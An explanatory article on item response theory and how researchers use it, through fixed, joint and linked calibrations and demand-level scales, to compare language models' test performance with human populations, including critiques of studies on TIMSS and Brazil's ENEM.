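# Placing language models on human ability scales: item response theory, percentiles and normative bands

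## Ability, difficulty and the logit scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for tests. Each model gives the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly, based on the test taker's ability and the question's properties, especially its difficulty. Psychometricians developed the theory for testing people, and many large testing programmes use it to construct and score their tests, as Livingston notes in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*. Researchers now also apply it to large language models. If they have already estimated each question's difficulty from people's answers, they can give a language model the same questions and estimate its ability on the same scale as the people. That estimate seems to support statements such as "this model is at the 90th percentile of adults". Some researchers in this area use "alignment" to mean closeness to a human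 group, whereas in AI safety an aligned system is one with the values its makers intended.

The percentage of correct answers cannot support such comparisons, because it doesn't account for how hard the questions were. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, give an example with one easy question and two hard ones. Someone who solves the easy question and one hard question has the same accuracy as someone who solves both hard ones, though the second result suggests more proficiency. The problem is most obvious when two people take different tests. If one answers seven out of ten easy questions correctly and the other answers seven out of ten hard ones, both score 70%, but their results don't show equal ability.

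### The Rasch model

The simplest model that separates these two people is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It has one number for each test taker and one for each question, or item, as psychometricians say:

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and P depends only on the difference between them. When θ equals b, P is one half. It rises towards 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty and falls towards 0 as ability decreases relative to difficulty. Wright (1977), in *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model*, compares the procedure to measuring people's height by seeing which sticks of known length they are taller than.

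The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, P / (1 − P). In the Rasch model they equal e^(θ − b), so their natural logarithm is θ − b. The unit of this logarithm, and therefore of θ and b, is the logit. On an item of difficulty 0, a test taker with θ = 1 has odds of about 2.72 to 1, and one with θ = 3 has odds of about 20 to 1.

Take a test taker with θ = 1 and three items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1.

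| Difficulty b | θ − b | Odds of success | Probability P | Information P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting gap between ability and item difficulty. Raising ability from equal to the item's difficulty to one logit above it adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success, while raising it from three logits above to four adds only 3.

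The two people who scored 70% now get different ability estimates. If all ten items on a test have the same difficulty, seven right and three wrong suggest odds of 7 to 3. The natural logarithm of those odds is 0.85, so the estimate of θ is the difficulty plus 0.85. The first person, who took easy items with difficulty −1, gets an estimate of −0.15, while the second, who took hard items with difficulty 1, gets 1.85, two logits higher. This comparison is valid only if each item has the same difficulty for everyone who takes it, a condition called measurement invariance.

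Among people who take the same items, the Rasch model's ability estimate depends only on how many they got right. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, counts 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers on a five-item test but only six possible scores, each with a single ability estimate. So if both people in the example of Fang and colleagues had attempted all three questions, they would get the same estimate. The person who solved both hard questions failed the easy one, which lowers their estimate as much as the extra hard question raises it. Test takers get credit for difficulty when they face different items.

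### Discrimination and guessing

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, gave items more freedom. In the two-parameter logistic model each item has a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a = 1 for every item, this is the Rasch model. A larger a makes the curve steeper, with a slope of a/4 at θ = b. The steeper the curve, the better the item separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it.

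Which questions a person answered correctly now matters, even when everyone takes the same test. Birnbaum showed that the relevant score is the sum of the discriminations of the correctly answered items, so an item with a = 2 counts twice as much as one with a = 1. The items' difficulties do not enter this sum. In *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, Briggs works through a test of two items, one with a = 1 and b = 0, the other with a = 2 and b = 2. A person who solves only the first gets an estimate of about 1.05, and a person who solves only the second gets about 2.1. The second estimate is higher because the second item discriminates better, not because it is harder.

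Wright complained that such extra parameters "wreak havoc with the logic and practice of measurement". He objected that curves of unequal slope cross, so one item can be harder than another for weak test takers but easier for strong ones, which makes it unclear what "harder" means. He also objected that the discrimination estimates of his day tended to grow without limit unless the analyst put arbitrary bounds on them. He proposed choosing items with similar discriminations instead.

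Birnbaum had evidence that items on ordinary tests differ in discrimination. In data from 3,805 examinees on five language tests, the correlations between single items and the total score had standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.12 within each test, at least five times what sampling error would produce. The practical objection to the two-parameter model is also weaker now, because current software routinely fits it, usually by assuming a distribution of ability in the group whose answers calibrate the items. When Briggs fitted the model to 1,500 students' answers to 31 mathematics items from a Colorado state test, the discriminations ranged from 0.35 to 2.09. With a spread that wide, weighting the items equally loses information. Wright's point about crossing curves still applies to the two-parameter model, however.

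Multiple-choice tests raise a further difficulty, since someone who knows nothing still picks the right option now and then. The three-parameter model puts a floor, c, under the curve:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, c would be near 0.25. A test taker with θ = b then succeeds with probability (1 + c)/2, here 0.625, so b no longer marks even chances. Correct answers also become weaker evidence, because some are luck. For the hardest item in the worked example, a floor of 0.25 cuts the information from 0.25 to 0.15. Difficulty now also affects the weight of an answer. Counterintuitively, a correct answer adds less to the estimate the harder the item is for the test taker, because it is more likely to have been a guess. Partchev is also sceptical of c because people, not items, do the guessing, and they differ in how readily they guess and in how many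 wrong options they can first rule out.

Many papers include an extra constant in the exponent, often called D, and write it as −1.7a(θ − b). Fang and colleagues do so, and Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use 1.702. The constant is left over from older models built on the cumulative normal curve, which was awkward to compute. With a factor of 1.7, the logistic curve stays within 0.01 of the normal one everywhere, and Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, gives 1.702 as the value that minimizes the largest gap. No single factor matches the two curves exactly. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, puts the ratio at about 1.6 near even odds and 1.8 at a success rate of 96%.

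Including the constant 1.7 changes only the scaling, but overlooking it causes errors. For an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a test taker with θ = 1 succeeds with probability 0.73 without the constant and 0.85 with it. With the constant, one unit of θ equals 1.7 logits on that item. Strictly, only the Rasch model measures θ in logits for every item, because in the other models the log odds also depend on a.

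### Information and the standard error

A response gives the most information about ability when its outcome is uncertain. If a test taker is nearly certain to succeed, a correct answer barely changes the ability estimate. In the Rasch model, the information in one response is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. This peaks at 0.25 when ability equals difficulty. In the two-parameter model, it is multiplied by a², where a is the item's discrimination. The information in a whole test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

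For the test taker with θ = 1, the three items give a total information of 0.105 + 0.197 + 0.250 = 0.552, and so a standard error of 1.35 logits. The standard error describes how far estimates would scatter if the same person could take the same test many times without remembering it. Here it is larger than the distance between neighbouring items, so three questions give a very imprecise estimate of ability. The table shows how the standard error changes as items are added in equal numbers at the same three difficulties. The last column gives Wright's rule of thumb for tests pitched near the test taker's level, which is 2.5 divided by the square root of the number of items.

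| Items | Test information | Standard error (logits) | Wright's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| 12 | 2.21 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 5.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 120 | 22.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 55.2 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Halving the error in an ability estimate takes four times as many items. Even 30 well-placed items leave a 95% interval of about 0.8 logits on either side of the estimate.

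Items provide much less information when their difficulty is far from the test taker's ability. An item four logits below that ability carries information of about 0.018, so it takes about fourteen such items to equal one at the right level. A long test that is far too easy can therefore measure ability less precisely than a short one of suitable difficulty. Tests written for schoolchildren are usually this easy for a strong language model.

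Adding up information in this way assumes local independence, meaning that among people of equal ability, success on one item does not make success on another more likely. Five questions about the same paragraph, or five rewordings of one problem, can violate this assumption and make the computed standard error too small. The formula also treats item difficulties as known, but in practice they are estimated from a calibration sample. Wright approximates the error in these estimates as 2.5 divided by the square root of the number of people in the sample, or about 0.12 logits for 400 people and 0.25 for 100. He judged errors of that size too small to disturb the measurement of people on tests of more than 20 or 30 items.

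### Estimating θ, and the trouble with a perfect score

The scorer cannot observe θ directly, so he or she estimates it from a row of right and wrong answers and the item parameters obtained in calibration. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the value of θ that makes the observed row most probable. Under local independence, the probability of the whole row at any given θ is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. In the Rasch model, the estimate is also the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. In the worked example, with two of the three items correct, the estimate is 0.80.

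Computers estimate ability by repeatedly correcting an initial guess. Baker (2001) works through an example by hand in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, using three items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The examinee answers the first and third correctly and the second incorrectly. Baker starts with a guess of θ = 1. At that value, the differences between actual and expected item scores, weighted by discrimination, sum to −0.403, and the information is 0.520. Dividing the sum by the information gives a correction of −0.773, so the next guess is 0.227. The second correction is +0.097 and the third is below 0.001, so the procedure stops at about 0.32, with a standard error of 1.23.

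If every answer is correct, the procedure never stops, because any increase in θ makes those answers more probable. The likelihood has no peak, and the estimate is plus infinity. If every answer is wrong, the estimate is minus infinity. Baker describes programs that drop such examinees and print a row of asterisks. This affected only three of the 1,500 students in Colorado, two with full marks and one with none. But if a language model answers everything on a school test correctly, the test gives no finite estimate of its ability.

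Weighted likelihood estimation gives finite ability estimates even when all answers are right or all are wrong, as Partchev notes in *wle {irtoys}*, the documentation of a scoring program. It was designed to remove most of the bias of maximum likelihood, which places high scorers a little too high and low scorers a little too low. In the Rasch and two-parameter models, it multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the test information. A given test has almost no information at very high values of θ, so the weighted likelihood eventually falls as θ rises. The method works like a small correction to the raw score. *WMLE = Warm's Weighted Maximum Likelihood Estimation (WLE) = No*, in the manual for the Rasch program Winsteps, presents it that way. On the three-item test, a perfect 3 becomes about 2.66, and the estimate is the ability at which the expected score is 2.66.

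Bayesian estimators use more outside knowledge. They start from a prior, a distribution that describes where the test taker probably stands before the first answer, usually a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to represent the population. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives the posterior distribution. Its peak is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate and its mean the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate. For the three Rasch items, the four methods give these values:

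| Method | Two of three correct | Three of three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.80 | infinite |
| Weighted likelihood | 0.64 | 2.29 |
| MAP, standard normal prior | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| EAP, standard normal prior | 0.32 | 0.96 |

For ordinary scores, the choice between the first two methods hardly matters. Linacre (2007) notes in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures* that their estimates usually differ by less than the standard error, as they do here. For a perfect score, the estimate depends almost entirely on the formula. Three correct answers give 2.29 or 0.96, and the test cannot show which is closer to the true ability. A longer test narrows the gap between methods at ordinary scores, but maximum likelihood still gives no finite estimate for a perfect score.

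The prior pulls estimates towards the mean, so it also compresses the whole distribution. In the Colorado data, Briggs found a standard deviation of 1.16 for the finite maximum likelihood estimates and 0.92 for the EAP estimates, although the two correlated at 0.99. Test makers often accept this compression because EAP estimates, though more biased, have a smaller mean squared error. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* gives this reason for using EAP.

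Chapman (2022), in *Expected a posteriori scoring in PROMIS®*, defends using a prior to score a system of health questionnaires. Without one, software that searches for θ only between −4 and 4 would give every extreme response pattern a score of −4 or 4, and widening the range would change that score. Chapman justifies taking the prior from the population on the grounds that any respondent can reasonably be assumed to belong to it. That assumption is fair for patients, but a language model is not drawn from any human population. A human prior therefore pulls the model's score towards the human average without justification, and does so most strongly where the test provides the least information.

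### A scale without a natural zero

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and therefore each predicted probability. No amount of response data can determine where zero lies, so it has to be chosen. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves the predictions unchanged. Takayama and Shimizu therefore impose two constraints, one for the origin and one for the unit, and note that these can be based on the items or on a reference group of respondents. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting every discrimination to 1, but its zero must still be chosen.

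The meaning of an ability estimate depends on how the analyst fixes the scale. If the analyst fixes it on persons, giving the calibration group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then θ = 1 means one standard deviation above that group's average. If the analyst fixes it on items, which in the Rasch model can be done by setting their mean difficulty to 0, then θ = 1 means a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty. These can be very different levels of ability. For example, a calibration group of able students might average 1.5 on the item-based scale, so a person at 1 would be below the group's mean.

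Published scores are usually converted to more convenient numbers, which hides the choice of zero and unit. The health questionnaires that Chapman describes use 50 + 10θ, so the reference group averages 50. Fang and colleagues give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 as a typical scale for educational tests. Wright proposed 100 + 9.1θ for scales in logits, because a test-taker who scores 10 points above an item's difficulty then has a 75% chance of success, and one who scores 20 points above it has a 90% chance. These conversions only relabel positions on a scale. But two scales from separate calibrations may differ in both zero and unit, so a 1 on one cannot be compared with a 1 on the other until the scales are linked, for instance through items they have in common.

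Birnbaum saw that the choice of curve is itself partly a convention. For a single item, any steadily rising curve could link ability to success, because stretching or squeezing the ability scale turns one such curve into another. Choosing the logistic curve for the first item therefore partly defines what equal distances in ability are. Once that choice is made, claims about the shapes of the other items' curves can be tested against data. We can therefore be more confident in the order of test takers than in the distances between them. A gap of one logit has a precise meaning in terms of odds, but it does not prove that one person has a fixed amount more of an ability than another.

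### Scores against people and scores against a standard

A position on the scale becomes useful once there is something to compare it with. In criterion referencing, that is a standard of performance, which can be a task, a pass mark or a required level. Wright suggested treating milestones such as admission to a particular college as items, each with its own difficulty, and scoring them 1 for people who reach them and 0 for the rest. If admission had a difficulty of 1.5 logits, a student with θ = 1 would have a 38% chance of getting in, regardless of how many other students were better.

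Norm referencing instead compares the score with other people's scores. Wright held that norms are no more fundamental to calibrating items than the distribution of human heights is to marking a yardstick. Norms require a separate step, in which a sample from a defined group takes the test. A test taker can outscore 90% of a population and still fail a demanding standard, or score near the bottom and still meet an easy one.

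The usual norm-referenced measure is the percentile rank, which is the percentage of a reference population (the defined group of people used for comparison) that scores below a given score. It is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Percentile rank depends only on the order of people's scores, so it doesn't change if the ability scale is transformed in a way that preserves that order. Calculating it requires the distribution of scores in the population, which the item parameters alone do not provide.

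A percentile rank depends on how ties are counted. Suppose 600 people in a reference population of 1,000 score below a given score and 100 score exactly at it. Counting only those below gives a percentile rank of 60. Adding half of the ties, a common convention, gives 65, and adding all of them gives 70. Ties are normal on a Rasch test, since 30 items allow only 31 different scores. Among 1,000 people, about 32 share each score on average, and many more share each score near the middle.

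## Putting people and language models on one scale

A language model can have a percentile rank among people only if its ability estimate is on the same scale as theirs. The three ways to put them on one scale are to calibrate the items on people and score the model with the resulting item parameters, to calibrate on people and models together, and to calibrate on each group separately and then link the two scales. Calibrating on models alone ranks the models but gives no human percentile.

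Every design that includes people assumes measurement invariance, which means that people and language models of equal ability are equally likely to answer an item correctly. An item that is easier for models than for equally able people makes the models look more able than they are. If only a few items have this problem, an analyst can find them by comparing them with the rest. But if every item is easier for models by the same amount, an analyst cannot detect the advantage from the answers, because it affects them in the same way as higher ability.

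### Scoring a model on a human calibration

The simplest design holds a human calibration fixed. A testing organisation gives the items to a sample of people and estimates the item parameters from their answers. Researchers then give a language model the same items, mark its answers with the same key, and estimate its θ without changing the item parameters. Finally, they compare that θ with the distribution of θ among people.

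On the earlier three-item Rasch test, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, a language model that answers two items correctly gets the same ability estimate as a person who does, 0.80. Language models have no influence on the item parameters, so the design works with a single model, and scoring a hundred more would not change its estimate. The estimate is also 0.80 if the model solves the two harder items and fails the easiest one, a pattern expected in only about 9% of people who solve two of the three. The calculation gives a number for any row of answers, whether or not the human difficulties fit the language model.

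Lalor, Wu and Yu used this design in their 2016 paper, *Building an Evaluation Scale Using Item Response Theory*, for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to Takayama and Shimizu, Lalor and colleagues calibrated the scale on people's answers and used it to compare language-processing systems with a human population. They found that high accuracy did not always mean a high ability estimate.

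### PATCH and the lead over South Korea

Fang and colleagues turned the design into a general procedure called PATCH and tried it on school mathematics. In 2024, they scored GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision, two models that accept images as well as text. The published version, *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025), adds Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max.

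The test was the eighth-grade mathematics part of TIMSS 2011, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study. It covered 56 countries and regions, and in each one the organisers typically drew a random sample of about 150 schools and 4,000 students. They have released 88 of the items, along with the item parameters and the students' answers. Of these items, 48 are multiple choice, 30 are open questions marked right or wrong, and 10 are open questions with partial credit. More than a third include a picture or diagram, so the study needed models that accept images.

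Fang and colleagues converted the questions from a PDF file into text and images, and wrote a general instruction telling each model to reason step by step. Small changes in wording can change a model's answers, so they also wrote ten variants of the instruction. One put a heading in capitals, and another changed the order of a list. They tested each model with all eleven instructions and marked the answers by hand using the official TIMSS marking guide.

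The researchers used the three-parameter model for multiple-choice items and the two-parameter model for open questions marked right or wrong. For partial credit they used the generalised partial credit model, which gives a probability for each possible mark. Its log odds of getting one mark rather than the mark below it rise with θ, as the log odds of success do in the two-parameter model. They then estimated θ by maximum likelihood eleven times for each language model, once per instruction. They combined these estimates by inverse variance weighting, in which an estimate with half the standard error of another counts four times as much.

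GPT-4V came first on both percentage correct and the item response scale, ahead of the average student in every country and region. The order below it changed a little with the scoring method. Hungary, for instance, dropped five places on the item response scale. The more important change was in GPT-4V's lead over South Korea, which had the highest average among the student populations:

| Scoring method | Test of GPT-4V's lead over South Korea | Result |
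|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | t = 3.19, p < 0.01 | Clear lead |
| Item response scale | t = 1.25, p = 0.24 | No clear lead |

GPT-4V seemed to beat every human group on percentage correct, but on the item response scale it shared first place with South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei. Fang and colleagues conclude that the second analysis rules out superhuman performance, but this is too strong. A p-value of 0.24 means that the data do not distinguish GPT-4V from the average South Korean student, which does not show that they are equal.

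The analysis probably also understates the uncertainty in GPT-4V's score. Both tests have about 10 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the researchers treated the eleven instructions as eleven independent measurements. But the model was given the same 88 questions each time, so a lucky or unlucky match with those questions would not average out. Takayama and Shimizu make the related point that querying one model repeatedly can reduce noise but does not create new respondents. A wider interval would make the lead over South Korea even less certain.

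The tests compare GPT-4V with national averages, so "superhuman" here means only better than a national average. Even if the model had clearly beaten South Korea's average, many individual students would still have been ahead of it. Finding its percentile among South Korean eighth-graders would require comparing its θ with the full distribution of theirs.

Newer models have long since replaced all four, so their ranks are only of historical interest. The test would also be much less useful today, because a current model would probably answer nearly all of these eighth-grade questions correctly.

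### Brazil's university entrance examination

The *Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio* (ENEM), which Brazilian universities use for admission, is a harder test. INEP, the government institute that runs it, scores candidates with the three-parameter model and publishes the item parameters. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto applied those parameters to ten newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from April 2025. They used the 2022 and 2023 examinations, which together have 358 valid multiple-choice questions. Like INEP, they calculated EAP estimates with a standard normal prior. The table gives their results for eight of the models.

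| Model | Percentage correct | θ |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 2.74 |
| o1 | 91.7 | 2.25 |
| o3-mini | 90.5 | 2.24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.5 | 0.74 |

DeepSeek R1 answered about six more questions correctly than DeepSeek V3, yet its estimated ability (θ) is 0.43 lower. This can happen under the three-parameter model because the estimate depends on which questions a test taker gets right, not just how many. The prior also lowers the highest estimates, such as o3's.

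A weakness of these overall θ values is that they have no official counterpart, because INEP scores the four areas of the examination (mathematics, natural sciences, human sciences and languages) separately. The scores by area are closer to what a candidate receives, and they can differ widely even between models with similar overall accuracy. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same overall accuracy, but in mathematics GPT-4o scored −0.30 and DeepSeek R1 scored 1.71.

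One mathematics result is hard to believe. Llama 4 Scout answered 27% of the questions correctly and got a θ of 0.92, while Llama 4 Maverick answered 32% correctly and got −0.52. Scout may have happened to solve the items that discriminate best, but a gap of 1.44 in the wrong direction could also come from an error in matching answers to item parameters. Someone should check the individual answers before relying on either number.

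Taschetto and Fileto compared the models with 665,421 candidates who had taken the same versions of the exam. These candidates answered 39.8% of the questions correctly on average. The strongest models, such as o3, scored in the top 1%. In mathematics, though, four of the ten models answered fewer questions correctly than the average candidate, who got 34% right.

The study could only approximate the official scoring, because INEP does not fully disclose how it links each year's examination to its 2009 baseline. The models it tested are no longer current, though they are more recent than those in PATCH. Other researchers have used the same design with NAEP, the United States' national survey of school achievement.

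### Calibrating people and models together

In joint calibration, researchers put the answers from people and models in one table, with a row for each respondent and a column for each item, and estimate all the abilities and item parameters at once. They can still set the scale's zero and unit from the people's abilities alone. Because both groups' answers contribute to the item parameter estimates, joint calibration can help when there are too few people to calibrate the items well on their own.

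This also means that models can change the human scale. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for AI systems, and every respondent has an ability of 0. People then succeed half the time and the systems 12% of the time. If 155 people and 70 systems take the item, the pooled success rate is about 38%, which corresponds to a difficulty of 0.48. This estimate is too high for the people and too low for the systems. With 4,000 people and four systems, the difficulty would move by less than 0.01 from its human value, and joint calibration would give practically the same result as a fixed human calibration.

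In 2024 Gor, Daumé, Zhang and Boyd-Graber introduced CAIMIRA, an item response model for comparing how people and AI systems answer questions. According to Takayama and Shimizu, it learns from the right and wrong answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems, so nearly a third of the respondents were AI systems. CAIMIRA estimates several skills for each respondent instead of a single ability θ, and it relates the characteristics of each question to its content.

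A system can be ahead of most people on one skill and behind them on another, so each skill needs its own percentile. Each percentile would also describe only the people who took part, and a larger population could have a quite different distribution. Among 155 people, each person accounts for about 0.65 percentile points.

Joint calibration usually assumes that respondents are independent. Language models often are not, because many are versions of the same model or were trained on much the same data. Seventy related systems can therefore provide less information about an item than seventy unrelated people. Running one model many times does not solve this problem, but a 2026 study of medical ethics treated repeated runs of four models as simulated respondents alongside three physicians.

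Takayama and Shimizu suggest another way for models to help with a small human sample. Some models output the probability they assign to the correct option, which carries more information than a right or wrong answer. In simulations of model-only calibration, adding respondents with these probabilities improved the item parameters more than adding respondents with right or wrong answers. They think the same could work for people and models together, but only if there is good reason to put both on a common scale. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025) had already tried adding the answers of six language models to a small human sample, and the results depended on the method used to add them.

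### Linking two separate calibrations

Researchers can also leave the two groups apart at first. They calibrate the items once on people and once on models, and then use the items that both groups took to convert one scale into the other:

θ(people) = A × θ(models) + B

In the two-parameter model, A matches the units of the two scales and B matches their zeros. In the Rasch model, A is 1, and a simple way to find B is to subtract the shared items' mean difficulty on the models' scale from their mean difficulty on the human scale.

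The table shows two invented cases. In both, zero on the models' scale is the average model's ability. The items are easy for that model, so their difficulties are negative.

| Item | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models, case 1 | Difficulty for models, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −3.1 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| Mean | 0.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The mean difference is 2 logits in both cases, so a model at 0.5 on the models' scale moves to 2.5 on the human scale. In case 1 this makes sense because the shifted difficulties, −1.1, 0 and 1.1, are close to the human values. In case 2 the shifted difficulties are 1, −1 and 0, and the item that people find easiest is the hardest for models. No shift can align the two scales in that case, so the 2.5 has no clear meaning.

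This design makes such disagreements visible because it estimates a separate set of difficulties for models. With a fixed human calibration, an analyst would have to look for the mismatch in other ways. Lalor, Wu and Yu estimated item properties from crowds of neural networks in 2019 and found discrepancies between human and machine difficulty. However, the design needs enough different models to calibrate the items separately, because calibrations from only a few models are unreliable.

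*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares people's answers to a questionnaire with answers generated by language models, and includes a separate calibration for each source. The paper warns that the two calibrations are not linked, so a difference between their ranges of difficulty is not a difference on a common scale.

The same study also uses a compromise called partial anchoring. A questionnaire item with ordered answer categories has thresholds, which are the points where one category becomes more likely than the next. The researchers fixed these thresholds at their human values but estimated new item difficulties from the language models' answers, setting the mean difficulty to 0. This shows which items are relatively hard or easy for the models. But setting the mean to 0 removes any overall difference in difficulty between the groups,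 so the item difficulties cannot show how far apart people and models are.

### Scales built on models alone

Most item response studies of language models have no human respondents. They usually aim to compare models using fewer questions or to find bad questions. Metabench, for example, uses the records of more than 5,000 language models to select the most informative questions from six benchmarks. ATLAS picks each new question by how much information it should add about the model under test, so it needs far fewer questions for a precise estimate.

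On such a scale, a model's percentile is the percentage of models that score below it. Takayama and Shimizu demonstrate their method on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and use the models on a public leaderboard as the reference group. A θ of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average leaderboard model. The median difficulty of the high-school mathematics questions is 2.33, excluding those that did not separate the models at all. A model 2.33 standard deviations above the average would thus have an even chance of answering a typical one correctly. These data don't show how many high-school students could answer it.

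Even the ranking of models depends on how researchers collect the answers. Twenty-two of the models were in two databases, one recording the probability of each answer option and the other recording whether the model's written answer was correct. Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in ability between the two. A model's percentile on a human scale may also change with the testing procedure.

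### Scales of what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used rubrics to rate difficulty rather than estimating it from anyone's answers. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands that a task can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, or reasoning about what other people believe. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o then used the rubrics to label 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

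A model's ability on a given scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the researchers select questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit a logistic curve. Llama-3.1-405B, one of 15 models in the study, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. A model's score depends only on its own results. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe*, which profiles 21 models, lists this as an advantage over scales that change whenever someone adds a model.

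The levels are spaced according to how many people could answer questions at each one. Zhou and colleagues began with the knowledge scales, where the levels roughly follow elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They used statistics on how many people reach each stage to judge that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, then extended this rule of thumb to all the scales. They also define the levels formally by whether a group of 10^l people would, with 95% probability, include at least one who answers correctly. The last column below gives the lowest success rate that meets this condition.

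| Level | Rule of thumb | Group size | Lowest success rate for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.0030% |

Any percentiles derived from these levels are untested, because the researchers did not give the questions to a sample of people to check the rule of thumb. By that rule, about one person in 2,000 could answer a question at level 4.3, so Llama-3.1-405B would seem to know more natural science than 99.95% of people. The researchers did find good agreement between GPT-4o's labels and the consensus of five human annotators. This suggests that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people would, but it is not evidence about how many people can answer the questions.

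There is also a mathematical problem, because the share of people who answer a question correctly is not the share whose ability reaches its level. If everyone in a population has a 10% chance of success, then 10% of answers are correct, but nobody has the 50% chance that defines ability at that level. A more realistic case is a Rasch item that 10% of people answer correctly, in a population whose abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one logit. The item's difficulty is about 2.6 logits above the average ability, and only about 0.5% of people have an ability that high. The rule of thumb puts the item at level 2, so a model with an ability of 2 would be ahead of about 99.5% of this population, not 90%. The two figures are closer when abilities vary more or the item discriminates better, so the conversion requires data on both, which the demand levels do not contain.

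A follow-up, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), replaces the rule of thumb with known human success rates on public questions. The people who answered are rarely typical of humanity, so a language model adjusts each rate for demographic differences to estimate p, the success rate in the world population. The difficulty level is L = −log p, in a chosen base. With base 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has a level of 2.

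This gives the levels a much firmer basis, though the estimates for the world population are only as accurate as the language model's adjustment. It still describes only how many people succeed on each question. A percentile requires the distribution of ability, which these separate success rates do not determine.

### The human data that each design needs

| Design | Human data | Data from models | Human percentile |
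|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human calibration | Item parameters, and the distribution of scores in the reference population | Answers from one model | Yes, if the items work the same way for the model |
| Joint calibration | Each person's answer to each item | Answers from the models in the calibration | Yes, if the people represent a defined population |
| Linked calibrations | Item parameters for the shared items, and the distribution of scores | Answers from many models | Yes, if the two sets of difficulties agree |
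| Models alone | None | Answers from many models | No |
| Demand scales | A rule of thumb, or success rates for each question | Answers from one model | Not directly |

A fixed human calibration is the least demanding way to get a percentile, since the publisher can release item parameters without releasing anyone's answers. Researchers also need to know which item response model the parameters belong to and whether its formula includes the constant 1.7. Joint calibration requires the full table of answers, which is harder to share because it contains a record for each person.

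All the designs need the test questions, which are often the hardest part to obtain. Fang and colleagues give two reasons why publishers withhold them. The SAT, a university admission test in the United States, is a commercial product. PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, reuses some questions in different years to measure change over time. If students could practise those questions, the survey would show an improvement in ability that had not happened.

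Fang and colleagues knew of only two academic tests that researchers could use without a formal agreement, and only for certain years. These were TIMSS and PIRLS, a related survey of reading among 9- and 10-year-olds. They prepared further sets of TIMSS questions for language models, including 40 items in advanced mathematics and 39 in advanced physics. Both sets have results from final-year students in ten countries, and both should be harder for a model to answer perfectly than the eighth-grade test. ENEM is also available without a formal agreement, because INEP publishes the questions, the item parameters and anonymous records of each candidate's answers.

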